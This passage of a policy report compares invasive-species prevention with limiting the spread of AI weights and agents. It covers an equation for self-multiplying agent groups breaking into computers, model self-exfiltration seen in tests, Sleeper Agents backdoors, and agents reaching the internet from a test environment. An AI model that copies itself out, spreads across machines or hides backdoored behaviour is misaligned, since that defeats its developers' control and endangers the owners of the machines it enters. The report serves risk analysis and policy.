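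Managers can use the threshold without knowing exactly where it lies. Liebhold and Tobin (2010), in *Exploiting the Achilles heels of pest invasions*, point out that a species often spreads by occasional long jumps, which start isolated colonies ahead of the main front. These colonies grow and merge, which greatly speeds up the invasion. While they are small they are close to dying out, so finding and eradicating them then is efficient. Tobin, Berec and Liebhold (2011), in *Exploiting Allee effects for managing biological invasions*, add that managers can strengthen an Allee effect, or create one where none existed.

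The American programme for the moth, Slow the Spread, does both. According to Coleman, who manages it for the US Forest Service, it builds on five earlier programmes that began in 1923. Staff use traps to find the colonies ahead of the front, and aircraft then treat most of them with synthetic female scent, so that males follow scent that doesn't lead to females.

The arithmetic behind this resembles the establishment formula. *Optimizing strategies for slowing the spread of invasive species* assumes that males search independently, so the chance that no male finds a given female is e^(−λn), where n is the density of males and λ measures how easily one male finds her. To use invented values, if the false scent cuts λn from 30 to 3 in a densely infested forest, about 95% of females still mate. In a sparse colony where λn starts at 3, the same tenfold cut leaves 74% of them unmated. The scent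 therefore works against small colonies but is of little use in the middle of an outbreak.

*Efficacy of Mating Disruption Treatments Against Spongy Moth* (Onufrieva, Hickman and Coleman, 2026) reports that the programme treats more than 100,000 hectares a year this way. The programme counts a treatment as effective if traps catch at least 90% fewer males for eight weeks. In the paper's own trial, drones applied the scent to one-hectare plots, and the standard dose cut catches by an average of 97%. A year later the leftover scent cut catches by only 28%, so managers can't rely on one treatment to suppress mating for a second season.

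The scent also costs less, at about $8 an acre compared with about $115 for two sprayings of a bacterial insecticide, calculated from the State of Indiana's figures for 2025.

*Efficacies and Second-Year Effects of SPLAT GM™ and SPLAT GM™ Organic Formulations* reports that the moth's advance has slowed since 2000 from about 21 kilometres a year to less than 4. The comparison is with earlier decades, not with an untreated front, so the programme may not account for all of the slowdown. Still, the moth has not run out of forest, since more than 70% of the area that could support it remained uninvaded.

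### An equation for AI agents

An AI agent needs no mate, so it has no Allee effect of the moth's kind. Crawley and Tanaka suggest that it may have another. Agents that share discoveries and divide the work may break into computers that none of them could enter alone, and a larger group would then add new members more easily. Their equation for the size of such a group is

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

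- N is the number of active agents, and dN/dt is how fast that number changes.
- τ (tau) is the average time that one attempt to add agents takes.
- p(N) is the chance that a joint attempt by N agents succeeds.
- κ (kappa) is the average number of agents that a successful attempt adds for each existing one.
- μ (mu) is the fraction of existing agents that the group can expect to lose during one attempt.

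On average, each attempt adds κp(N) agents per member and the group loses μ per member, so the group grows when p(N) is greater than μ/κ.

Agents that work separately have no such population threshold. Each has a fixed chance of success, and if that chance is below μ/κ, a thousand agents decline at the same proportional rate as ten.

Cooperation can mean that a group grows only if it starts above a certain size. As an invented example, let κ be 2 and μ be 0.2, so that the group needs a success chance of 0.1 to hold steady. Suppose that one agent succeeds with a chance of 0.05 and that every doubling of the group adds 0.02, which makes p(N) = 0.05 + 0.02 log₂N. The threshold is then just below six agents, so a group of four, with a chance of 0.09, shrinks, and a group of eight, with a chance of 0.11, grows.

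If defenders remove agents twice as fast, μ rises to 0.4. The group then needs a success chance of 0.2, and the threshold rises from about six agents to about 181. This is the model's closest equivalent to the false scent, because a moderate increase in losses leaves far more groups too small to grow.

The same sensitivity helps the agents when they improve. If a single agent's chance rose from 0.05 to 0.1, the threshold would drop to one and no longer provide any protection. The best open-weight model already succeeded in a third of its runs against Palisade's undefended servers.

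Crawley and Tanaka use a different curve for p(N), in which each doubling of the group removes a fixed share of the remaining chance of failure. In their illustration, a laboratory tests 16 agents, finds a success chance of 0.10, which is below the 0.20 they need to multiply, and concludes that the agents are safe. If each doubling removes about 2.4% of the remaining chance of failure, the same agents would start to multiply once the group reached about 463. The paper therefore recommends that companies increase the size of their agent groups gradually and re-estimate the threshold for each new model.

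The evidence for the curve is thin. OpenAI has published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of finding working attacks on known software flaws. The curve fits these results, but many other curves would too. The estimated gain from cooperation also varies almost threefold with the model's settings. In the illustration above, that range would put the threshold anywhere from about 90 agents to about 1,800. The test also did not require agents to set up further agents. OpenAI has separately run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem.

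Crawley and Tanaka openly state two simplifications in the model. One is that resources never run short, so κ stays the same however large the group becomes. This can't be true for long, since only a limited number of machines are both easy to enter and powerful enough to run a model. Scarcity would stop the group from growing endlessly, but it hardly affects the threshold for takeoff. If the invented example had only 1,000 suitable machines, and κ fell in proportion as agents occupied them, the group would level off at around 570 agents and the threshold would still be about six.

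The assumption that losses are a constant fraction matters much more. Large groups are presumably easier to notice. If every doubling of the group in the example raised μ by 0.04, losses would keep pace with the gains from cooperation and no group of any size would grow. But if nobody notices a handful of agents and μ is only 0.05 for small groups, a single agent could multiply and there would be no threshold. Without measured losses, nobody can say which case is more realistic.

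A third difficulty is that the equation tracks averages. In the example with eight agents, 89 attempts in 100 fail, and each failure shrinks the group by about a fifth. Each success nearly triples it. The average size over many such groups rises, but most of them die out and a few account for all the growth. So being slightly above the threshold does not guarantee takeoff. The number of groups that get started also matters, and the establishment formula is a better guide to its effect.

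*The Ecology of AI Risk*, a RAND publication (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), takes a broader approach to the same problem. It derives three indicators from ecologists' models of populations and whole ecosystems, and proposes them for assessing the risk from uses of AI in general. Any indicator of whether agents are multiplying would need measured rates of both gain and loss.

### One copy is enough

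A weight file has no threshold of this kind, because it doesn't need other copies nearby. Whether it takes hold depends on the person who has it. If that person made the effort to steal it, p, the chance that a copy takes hold, is probably close to 1.

At such values the number of arrivals makes little difference. If p is 0.9, ten stolen copies make it practically certain that somebody will put one to use, and a single copy still leaves a 90% chance. A tenfold cut therefore lowers the risk by only ten percentage points, whereas the same cut lowered it from 63% to 10% for a species with a p of 0.01. Cassey and colleagues' target of single figures is demanding for a port but would be far too lax for the weights of a dangerous model.

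The number of people with access does matter one step earlier, when only employees and contractors can reach the file. Most of them would never leak it. If each had a 1% chance of doing so, cutting access from a hundred people to ten would reduce the risk of a leak from 63% to 10%, as it does for the species. Once one willing outsider has a copy, that person can publish it for everyone else to download.

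## Has closing the routes of arrival slowed biological invasions?

Rules on the routes of arrival have slowed invasions in some places. The best-documented case is the Great Lakes, where the number of new species fell by about 85% after Canada and the United States made every ocean-going ship rinse its ballast tanks with seawater. An international standard for wooden crates and pallets has achieved less. Worldwide, species have kept reaching new places at least as fast as before.

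Governments have two main ways to cut arrivals. They can ban particular species, or they can regulate a whole pathway, such as shipping, whatever species it carries.

### Banned species

The main American list of banned animals goes back to the Lacey Act of 1900. Under this law the US Fish and Wildlife Service can declare a wild animal "injurious". People then need a permit to import it, which the Service grants only for purposes such as research or display in zoos. Unlisted animals can be imported unless another law forbids it.

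The list has lagged behind arrivals from the start. The original Act named the starling, which had lived in New York since 1890. Congress added the zebra mussel in 1990, two years after biologists found it in Lake St. Clair. Burmese pythons, imported as pets, were breeding in the Florida Everglades by 2000. In 2006 a Florida water agency asked the Service to list the snake, and the Service did so in 2012.

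Officials can act sooner when the danger is obvious. In 2016 the Service listed 201 species of salamander to keep out a skin fungus that was killing salamanders in Europe and had not been found in North America. But officials normally need evidence of harm, which tends to come from places the species has already invaded. Hulme (2021), in *Advancing One Biosecurity to Address the Pandemic Risks of Biological Invasions*, compares waiting for such evidence to closing the stable door after the horse has bolted. Even after an invasion there is often little evidence. Hulme cites reviews that found too little data to judge the environmental impact of 18% of alien plants and 70% of alien birds.

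Some arrivals have no history of invasion. *Global rise in emerging alien species results from increased accessibility of new source pools* (Seebens, Blackburn and colleagues, 2018) examined when established alien species were first recorded in each region. A quarter of the first records from 2000 to 2005 were of species that nobody had recorded as alien anywhere before, so a list based on harm done elsewhere could not have included them.

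Banning a species also gets harder once people make money from it. Keller (2026), in *Risk assessment for invasive species in the Laurentian Great Lakes Region*, notes that the trades in live bait, live food, aquarium animals and pond plants are growing and bring in more species than they used to. Governments have reason to allow most of this trade, so they need a way to identify the dangerous species before they go on sale.

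### Approval before import

Since 1997, Australia has required anyone who wants to bring in a plant species new to the country to get it approved first, which keeps out plants that nobody has assessed. The Lacey Act, by contrast, allows imports of animals that haven't been assessed.

Assessors answer up to 49 questions about a plant, such as whether it suits Australia's climate, how its seeds travel and whether it is a weed elsewhere, and the answers add up to a score. Australia admits plants that score below 1, rejects those that score above 6, and requires further study of those in between.

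*Consistent accuracy of the Australian weed risk assessment system across varied geographies* (Gordon, Onderdonk and colleagues, 2008) compared tests of this system in several parts of the world. On average, the system rejected about 90% of the plants known to be serious invaders and accepted about 70% of those known to be harmless. Because most plants are harmless, most of those it rejects or delays are harmless too. If importers proposed 1,000 species and 20 of them would become serious weeds, the system would reject 18 of the weeds but also reject or delay about 294 harmless plants, or about 16 for every weed it stopped.

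Whether screening plants is worthwhile depends on how much a weed costs compared with the value of a lost garden plant. Keller, Lodge and Finnoff (2007), in *Risk assessment for invasive species produces net bioeconomic benefits*, estimated that screening would save Australia about $1.7 billion over 50 years after subtracting the value of the harmless plants it would keep out.

The score still depends partly on a plant's record elsewhere, so Hulme's objection applies here too, though less strongly because many of the questions are about biology. More basically, approval works only when somebody applies for it, and nobody applies to import a mussel larva in a ballast tank or a beetle in a crate. (Similarly, a developer could ask for permission to publish a model's weights, but a thief would not.) To keep out stowaways, governments have to regulate the pathways by which they arrive.

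### Ballast water

Ballast rules work without anyone knowing which species a ship is carrying. Starting in 1993, after a few years of voluntary measures, ships carrying ballast into the Great Lakes from overseas had to exchange it for seawater in mid-ocean. The exchange removes or kills most freshwater organisms, and any sea creatures that replace them cannot breed in the lakes.

Ricciardi notes in *Patterns of invasion in the Laurentian Great Lakes* (2006) that the exchange leaves some coastal and inland species in the tanks, although fewer of them may be alive. The rule also had a large loophole, which he described in The Conversation's *Ballast water management is reducing the flow of invasive species* (2022). It did not apply to ships that arrived full of cargo and declared that they had no ballast on board, and these ships made up most of the traffic. Their tanks still held an average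 of 47 tonnes of water and 15 tonnes of sediment that the pumps could not reach, with live freshwater animals in both. After unloading at one lake port, these ships took on lake water, which mixed with what was left in the tanks, and they pumped the mixture out at the next port, where they loaded new cargo.

Canada closed the loophole in 2006 and the United States in 2008. Crews now have to flush nearly empty tanks with seawater until the water left in them is as salty as the ocean, and inspectors check every ship before it enters the lakes.

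Seawater is less useful when a ship sails between two seaports, because many harbour species tolerate salt. A 2004 convention of the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, therefore limits what a ship may discharge. Each cubic metre of discharged water must contain fewer than ten living organisms of 50 micrometres (a twentieth of a millimetre) or more, and each millilitre must contain fewer than ten between 10 and 50 micrometres. The convention also limits three kinds of microbe that endanger human health. Most crews meet the limits by filtering the water and then treating it with ultraviolet light or chlorine.

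These limits are strict, but a ship discharging 10,000 cubic metres of water could meet them and still release almost 100,000 of the larger organisms. The convention took effect in 2017 and the last ships had until September 2024 to comply, so it is too early to tell whether it has reduced invasions. The evidence from the Great Lakes is about flushing with seawater.

### What happened in the Great Lakes

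Ricciardi and Hugh MacIsaac published the main test of the flushing rule in 2022, in *Vector control reduces the rate of species invasion in the world's largest freshwater ecosystem*. They counted the non-native species newly found living in the Great Lakes basin during three 13-year periods: one without compulsory ballast rules, one with the exchange rule and its loophole, and one with flushing.

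Sturtevant, Mason and colleagues (2019) made a separate count in *Recent history of nonindigenous species in the Laurentian Great Lakes*. They revised the list of established species, corrected many of the dates, and assigned each species to its most probable route of arrival. Their first period is longer, covering the 25 years before the 1993 rule.

| Ballast rules | New species in 13 years (Ricciardi and MacIsaac) | New species per year (Sturtevant and colleagues) | Share attributed to ballast (Sturtevant and colleagues) |
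|---|---|---|---|
| None compulsory | 19 | 1.68 | 62% |
| Exchange, with the loophole | 26 | 1.61 | 52% |
| Exchange and flushing | 4 | 0.27 | None |

The two counts agree well. The 1993 rule made little or no visible difference, but the number of new species fell by more than 80% once flushing became compulsory. That rule exempted most ships, which seems to have left enough arrivals for invasions to continue at nearly the same rate. Ricciardi (2023) points out that it took years for anyone to notice the 1993 rule had failed.

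The study has no comparison group, so something else that changed at about the same time could have caused the drop. Ricciardi and MacIsaac found that water temperature, the number of ships and how much biologists searched did not explain it, even in part. Public education and bans on selling certain species may have helped, but Ricciardi considers the ballast rules by far the main cause.

Sturtevant and colleagues were more cautious. Species can live in a lake for years before anyone finds them, so some of those found between 1994 and 2006 may have arrived before the exchange rule, which would make the rule look less effective than it was. Earlier invaders may also have changed the lakes in ways that helped later ones settle, which could have hidden a real reduction in arrivals.

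The flushing rule could also look more effective than it is if some recent arrivals have not yet been discovered. This is less likely now than it was in 2019. The *State of the Great Lakes 2025 Report* (2026), the two countries' official assessment, covers the years up to 2023 and still lists no new species thought to have come in ballast water since 2006. Some could be found later, but after 17 years there are unlikely to be many.

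Figures from Sturtevant and colleagues imply that the rate also fell for species not attributed to ballast water, from about 0.77 a year under the exchange rule to 0.27 afterwards. This drop may be partly chance, because it is a fall from about ten species to three, and some of the earlier species may have come in ballast water unnoticed. If these explanations do not fully account for it, something besides the ballast rules was also reducing arrivals, and the rules contributed somewhat less than the 85% figure suggests. They probably still account for most of the decline, because species attributed to ballast water went from about 0.84 a year to none, and the change came soon after the loophole closed.

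The official report rates prevention in the lakes as "Good" but the impacts of the invasive species already there as "Poor". It finds that the combined impact of these species has more than doubled since 1950. The bloody red shrimp, a small crustacean from the Black and Caspian Sea region, was one of the last invaders to arrive in ballast water. By 2008 it was living in four of the five lakes, and it has since reached the fifth, Lake Superior, as The Manchester Mirror (2026) reported.

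Ships that never leave the lakes can carry such species from port to port, and they cannot flush their tanks with seawater on the way. Canada is therefore requiring these ships to have treatment systems too, by 2030 at the latest. Other routes from outside also remain open. Four new species of tiny crustacean established themselves between 2014 and 2023, and all of them probably arrived by routes other than ballast water. Ricciardi describes the trade in live animals and plants as still largely unregulated.

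### Wooden crates and pallets

Beetles and other insects that bore into wood can cross an ocean inside a pallet. In 2002 the members of the International Plant Protection Convention, a treaty on plant pests, adopted a standard for wood packaging called ISPM 15. It requires exporters to treat the wood by heating its core to 56 °C for at least 30 minutes or by fumigating it with methyl bromide. A stamp on the treated wood shows the country, the company and the treatment method.

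The United States phased in the standard between September 2005 and July 2006. *Effectiveness of the International Phytosanitary Standard ISPM No. 15* (Haack, Britton and colleagues, 2014) compared the wood that arrived before and after. Most inspection records are unsuitable for this comparison because inspectors choose suspicious cargo and record only the pests they find. The study used data from a separate US programme in which inspectors opened randomly chosen containers, usually two a week at each of more than 40 ports, and also recorded shipments without pests.

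Between 2003 and 2009, the share of shipments with live pests in the wood fell by 36% to 52%, depending on the starting point. For some starting points, the drop was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers calculated that they would have had at least a 95% chance of detecting a true drop of 90%. So the standard probably fell well short of its original aim to "practically eliminate" the risk from most of the pests it covered. In 2009 the treaty's members changed the aim to reducing the risk "significantly".

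A thesis from Chile, which Haack and colleagues cite, found a similar drop of 47%, but the difference could easily be chance. The figures correspond to about 14 infested shipments out of 7,733 before the standard and 3 out of 3,137 afterwards. Such effects are hard to measure because infested wood is rare, so researchers have to inspect thousands of shipments to find a few cases.

Insects still get through, partly because the treatment is imperfect. The US Forest Service's *Heat Treatment Kills Most, but Not All, Wood Borers* reports tests in which some insects survived the approved temperatures. Insects can also move into wood after treatment, especially if it still has bark on it, a problem that *Bark- and wood-borer colonization of logs and lumber after heat treatment* examined in field tests. The first version of the standard allowed bark, but since 2009 exporters have had to remove all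 but small patches. The stamp also shows only that a company says it treated the wood, so a careless or dishonest company can stamp wood that is still infested.

The measurements may also understate what the standard achieved. It was three years old when the United States began to enforce it, so some exporters were probably treating their wood already, which would have lowered the "before" figure. The data end in 2009, too early to show much effect from the bark rule. Still, when Haack, Hardin and colleagues published a follow-up in 2022, *Wood borer detection rates on wood packaging materials entering the United States*, Haack told the US Forest Service that "live borers continue to be found by many countries".

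Halving the number of infested crates cuts the risk that a pest will establish itself by less than half. If each infested crate carries a 1% chance, cutting the number from 100 to 50 a year lowers the yearly risk from 63% to 39%, by the formula from the previous section. The Great Lakes rules had a bigger effect partly because salt kills most freshwater animals, and partly because every ship must pass through the same narrow seaway, where inspectors can check it. Wood packaging, by contrast, comes from thousands of companies and enters through hundreds of ports.

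### The worldwide record

Seebens, Blackburn and colleagues (2017) compiled the best-known worldwide record of alien species in *No saturation in the accumulation of alien species worldwide*. It contains 45,813 first records, each giving the year an established alien species was first reported in a country or island group. The number of new records per year rose over two centuries, and 37% of the records date from 1970 to 2014. The increase showed no sign of levelling off for most groups of organisms, but new records of mammals and fish fell after about 1950.

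In 2023 the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which assesses research for governments, reached a similar conclusion in its report on invasive species. It counted more than 37,000 alien species established worldwide, with about 200 more each year. Only 17% of countries had laws specifically on invasive species.

Some of the rise in these counts may be due to biologists now searching more places more thoroughly. But species that arrived recently have often not been discovered yet, so the counts for the latest years are too low.

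Few pathways had rules like those in the Great Lakes during most of the period, so the worldwide rise does not show that such rules fail elsewhere. The records collected by Seebens and colleagues end three years before the ballast water convention took effect, and the wood standard covers only one kind of cargo. *One Biosecurity is essential to implement One Health* (Hulme, Dechoum and colleagues, 2025) lists both agreements among the main international rules on biological threats, but neither covers the trade in pets or aquarium fish.

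Growing trade explains part of the rise. The weight of goods carried by sea roughly quadrupled between 1970 and 2019. If a rule halves the share of crates that contain insects while the number of crates doubles, the same number of infested crates arrives as before. A rule can therefore prevent an increase in invasions without causing a fall, and a prevented increase is much harder to demonstrate.

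But trade volume is only part of the explanation. Seebens and colleagues studied species that had never been alien anywhere before and found that larger imports from traditional trading partners could not account for their numbers. New trade links had given species from other regions their first chance to travel. A country that starts trading with a new region can therefore receive unfamiliar species even if its total imports stay the same. This is another reason lists fall behind, whereas heating a crate kills most insects, whether or not the species are known.

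At the 2022 United Nations biodiversity conference in Montreal, governments agreed to cut the rate of new invasions by at least half by 2030. The rate in the Great Lakes has already fallen by more than that. Ricciardi calls the target ambitious for the world as a whole, but thinks even a small reduction would be worthwhile.

### What prevention costs

Prevention is worth paying for when it costs less than the damage it is expected to avoid. If an invasion would cost a lake's users $10 million, and washing boats lowers the chance of invasion by five percentage points, the washing is worth up to $500,000. Even a rule that only postpones the invasion by ten years saves about $3.9 million at an interest rate of 5%, because paying $10 million in ten years is equivalent to paying about $6.1 million today.

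Leung, Lodge and colleagues (2002) made a more elaborate calculation of this kind for zebra mussels in *An ounce of prevention or a pound of cure*. Their model compared the cost of keeping mussels out of a lake with the cost of living with them, including the cost to a power station that draws its cooling water from the lake. They found that protecting one such lake would be worth up to $324,000 a year. In 2001 the US Fish and Wildlife Service spent $825,000 managing all aquatic invaders in all US lakes.

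Actual spending follows the opposite pattern. *Biological invasion costs reveal insufficient proactive management worldwide* (Cuthbert, Diagne and colleagues, 2022) adds up the costs reported around the world since 1960, including only those judged reliable and actually incurred.

| Reported since 1960 | Billions of US dollars, 2017 values |
|---|---|
| Damage from invasive species | 1,130.6 |
| Management after a species arrived | 72.7 |
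| Prevention before a species arrived | 2.8 |

Some management spending fit neither category. Management spending typically began 11 years after the first reports of damage. The researchers estimated that these delays added about $1.2 trillion to the cost of invasions.

Nobody knows how much damage the $2.8 billion spent on prevention averted, because damage from invasions that never happened cannot be recorded. The table therefore does not show that each dollar of prevention saves hundreds of dollars of damage. The records are also very uneven. North America accounts for 54% of the reported management spending and Oceania for another 30%, probably because of good record-keeping as well as large budgets. The $1.2 trillion is the least certain figure, since it depends on a model of what would have happened if governments had acted at once.

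The estimate by Leung and colleagues depends on its assumptions too. Mussels can do unusually expensive damage in a lake with a power station, and the result would be lower for a lake that few boats visit, where mussels might never arrive. The model also requires a figure for how much a measure lowers the chance of invasion, and there was little evidence on that in 2002. The Great Lakes study later provided some for ballast water, and the tests of wood packaging provided some for ISPM 15. *Pathway-level risk analysis* (Leung, Springborn and colleagues, 2014) uses the finding that the wood standard roughly halves infestation, and still estimates that the standard's benefits to the United States would exceed its costs by billions of dollars by 2050. In the early years the costs exceed the benefits, because treatment is paid for immediately while the avoided damage builds up over decades.

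The case for prevention is strongest when an established species has to be controlled indefinitely. Canada and the United States have cut the Great Lakes population of sea lamprey, a parasitic fish that kills lake trout, by about 90%, but they have to repeat the work every year. When travel restrictions and bad weather interrupted it in 2020 and 2021, lamprey numbers rose. According to the *State of the Great Lakes 2025 Report*, they now exceed the target in four of the five lakes.

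## By what routes could model weights and agents spread, and which are regulated?

Current laws mainly cover one route, the theft of weights from large developers. California and the European Union both require these developers to plan against theft, but neither sets a minimum level of security. Developers remain largely free to publish weights, and legislators have written very little about agents that move between computers on their own.

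### AI routes in the six pathway classes

The six classes of pathway used under the Convention on Biological Diversity are based on a scheme that Philip Hulme and colleagues proposed in *Grasping at the Routes of Biological Invasions* (2008). The scheme appeals to regulators mainly because they can hold someone responsible for each class. The person who applies to release a species is responsible for a release, the importer for an escape, the exporter for a contaminant, the carrier for a stowaway, and the builder of a canal for species that spread through it. For unaided spread, the polluter-pays principle applies, and the responsible party is whoever let the species into the place it spread from.

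Publishing weights is a release, like a fisheries agency stocking a lake with foreign trout. In both cases, the act is deliberate and everyone knows who did it. A person who deliberately launches a self-copying agent also makes a release, though probably without seeking approval first. The comparison is weakest on survival, because many released animals die, while a popular model is copied to thousands of disks within days.

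Theft of model weights belongs under escape, although a mink can get out of a fur farm by itself and a weight file spreads only if somebody copies it. The closest biological case is a break-in, such as the one in 1998 when animal-rights activists released thousands of mink from a farm in Hampshire, England. Stolen weights can be harder to notice than missing mink, because the developer still has the original file.

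Developers also have more than one copy to guard. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that ordinary training spreads copies of a model across many chips and saves many intermediate versions. Exfiltration by the model itself, which has so far happened only in tests, is a much closer match for escape, because the model gets itself out, as an escaping animal does.

Hidden behaviour in a downloaded model is a contaminant, like an insect that arrives unnoticed in a crate of fruit. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when the year was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behaviour. Unlike an insect, which can leave the fruit, hidden behaviour spreads only as far as people copy the model or build new ones from it.

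Stolen cloud credentials are the hardest to classify. They come closest to the stowaway class, since an agent on a stolen account travels on a service that somebody else set up and pays for. But a credential is better described as a vector, which either a thief or a spreading agent could use. In 2024 the security company Sysdig described thieves who ran hosted language models on stolen cloud accounts and left the owners with the bill. An agent that consists of a few text files and needs a hosted model could get access to one the same way.

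Little in AI corresponds to a corridor such as a canal, because the internet already connects nearly all computers. The corridor category is useful only for machines that someone has deliberately isolated. OpenAI's agents used a corridor in this sense to get from their test environment to the open internet in 2026, and the people who run such an environment can close that route.

An agent that moves on its own is a case of unaided spread. Somebody built it and either released it or let it escape, so there is always a "polluter" in principle, though that person may be hard to find. Tang and Saadé observe in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (2026) that the actions of long-running agents may not correspond clearly to any one human operator.

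Another route is the leak of a developer's methods, which may allow a rival laboratory to build a similar model. This route has no counterpart in biology, because nobody can rebuild a mussel from a description. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 ways in which such knowledge could leak, and some of it is brief enough to pass on in a short conversation.

| Route | Class | Who could close it | What binds them now |
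|---|---|---|---|
| Publication of weights | Release | Developer, model-hosting site, state | Risk assessment for the largest models in California and the EU; advance registration of listed exports in China |
| Theft by outsiders or insiders | Escape | Developer, its contractors and cloud provider | Security rules for large developers in California and the EU, and in Illinois from January 2027 |
| Exfiltration by the model | Escape | Developer | The same rules; the EU code names this route expressly |
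| Hidden behaviour in a download | Contaminant | Developer, model-hosting site | General law on fraud and computer misuse |
| Stolen cloud credentials | Stowaway (forced) | Account holder, cloud provider | General law on computer misuse and data security |
| Agent moving on its own | Unaided spread | Owners of machines, cloud and model providers, payment firms | Identity checks on payments; general liability law |

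### Keeping weights in

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised transfer by insiders or outsiders. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but each company decides how strong its security should be.

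The law also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to a state office, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. A theft that has not yet hurt anyone may therefore go unreported while few people have the file.

The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from 2025 sets out one way to comply. Signatories state which attackers they intend to keep out, and these must include insiders and outside criminals. The code treats a model that copies out its own weights as a form of insider threat. Signatories must also report a serious breach, including exfiltration, within five days, even if no one has been hurt. Developers that haven't signed, such as Meta, must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

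A law that the governor of Illinois signed in July 2026 requires model weights to be protected against theft, tampering and unauthorised access, starting on 1 January 2027, according to Nee (2026) in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports signs that a consensus is forming around safety frameworks that companies write and publish. Every company policy that METR compared in 2024 for *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* already included a commitment to secure weights against increasingly skilled thieves.

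A developer's promise to secure weights means little unless the developer says which attackers it could stop. Most people in the field describe this using a scale from a 2024 RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The scale has five security levels, and at each higher level the developer could probably stop a stronger class of attacker.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
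|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion |

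The report lists 38 distinct attack methods, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Higher security levels require keeping the weights on fewer machines and giving fewer people access. Levels near the top also require equipment with almost no connection to outside networks, which makes research slower and more expensive. The first version of a detailed standard for level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared only in May 2026.

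Developers rarely say which level they have reached, so outsiders have to estimate it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) puts the leading companies at roughly level 3. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, thought that most were between levels 2 and 3 and that a few had started on parts of level 4, but said that no company states this publicly. If these estimates are right, a determined state could probably steal the weights of most leading models.

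Plans for stronger security have been vague. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a review of company commitments, found that only Anthropic said it wanted to protect weights against states, and judged that Anthropic was not on course to do so by the time it expected to need that protection. Google DeepMind's plans went no higher than level 4, and only for models able to automate much of AI research.

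Contractors are a weak point even at a careful company, because security depends on their trustworthiness as well as that of the company's own staff. In April 2026, on the day Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unauthorised group reportedly used access meant for a contractor to reach and use the model. There are no reports that the group copied the model's weights.

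Researchers at RAND studied how the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries enforce security rules, and concluded that a working system needs a capable regulator, a way to check compliance, and penalties, as well as written requirements. SB 53 has penalties but no outside inspection of a company's security. Some checking may come from the White House, which has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) in the newsletter Transformer.

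### Publishing weights

Neither of the main laws on theft of model weights covers weights that have been published. SB 53 protects only "unreleased" weights. Under the EU code, the duty to secure a model ends when its developer publishes the weights, and it does not apply to a model less capable than one that anybody can already download. This makes some sense, because securing a file that is freely available elsewhere would achieve nothing. But it also means that one developer's decision to publish can lower the security required of others.

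Export controls are the obvious tool for states, but they are poorly suited to limiting the spread of models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The order concerned hosted models, which are the easiest for a developer to withdraw. Published weights have usually been regulated more lightly. A January 2025 US rule on exports of the most capable closed weights did not cover models whose weights were public, and the Department withdrew that rule a few months later.

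China's draft controls of October 2026 make almost the opposite division. They cover 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that they would restrict the deployment of listed models abroad but let foreigners keep using them through websites and apps. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026). Simplified licensing would at least let officials look at a new model before its release, after which the exemption for public technology would apply.

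An article in Just Security argues against any export controls on open models. It says the controls would end open access by forcing developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, and would do little about domestic misuse. An article in Tech Policy Press also opposes banning open models, but argues that risk rules should still apply to them. It proposes requiring every developer to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level, whether or not the developer then publishes the model. This requirement resembles Australia's assessment of new plants before import.

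In the United States, any such approval system may also be challenged on First Amendment grounds, a defence that importers of pythons have not had. Nobody knows yet whether courts will treat model weights as protected speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, advises legislators to build free-speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for the courts to decide.

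Barnett would act even earlier, by preventing companies from training catastrophically dangerous models. Barnett argues that once such a model exists, nobody can prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. If only a limited group has the weights, the authorities might be able to stop further spread, but could hardly verify that they had succeeded. If thousands of people have downloaded a model small enough to run on an unmonitored group of chips, stopping its use may be impossible. Training is also far easier to monitor, because it may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running the finished model needs only a few. Invasive species law has no equivalent to preventing training, because governments cannot stop a species from existing.

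### Agents and the machines they need

An agent needs computers to move to, but most rules on computing power are not meant to limit the spread of agents. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). The rule gives data centres a reason to identify their large customers, which is a step towards noticing an agent that rents in bulk. But it depends on the customer's nationality, so it would not target an agent renting a few chips with a stolen American identity. It also does not cover cheap household devices.

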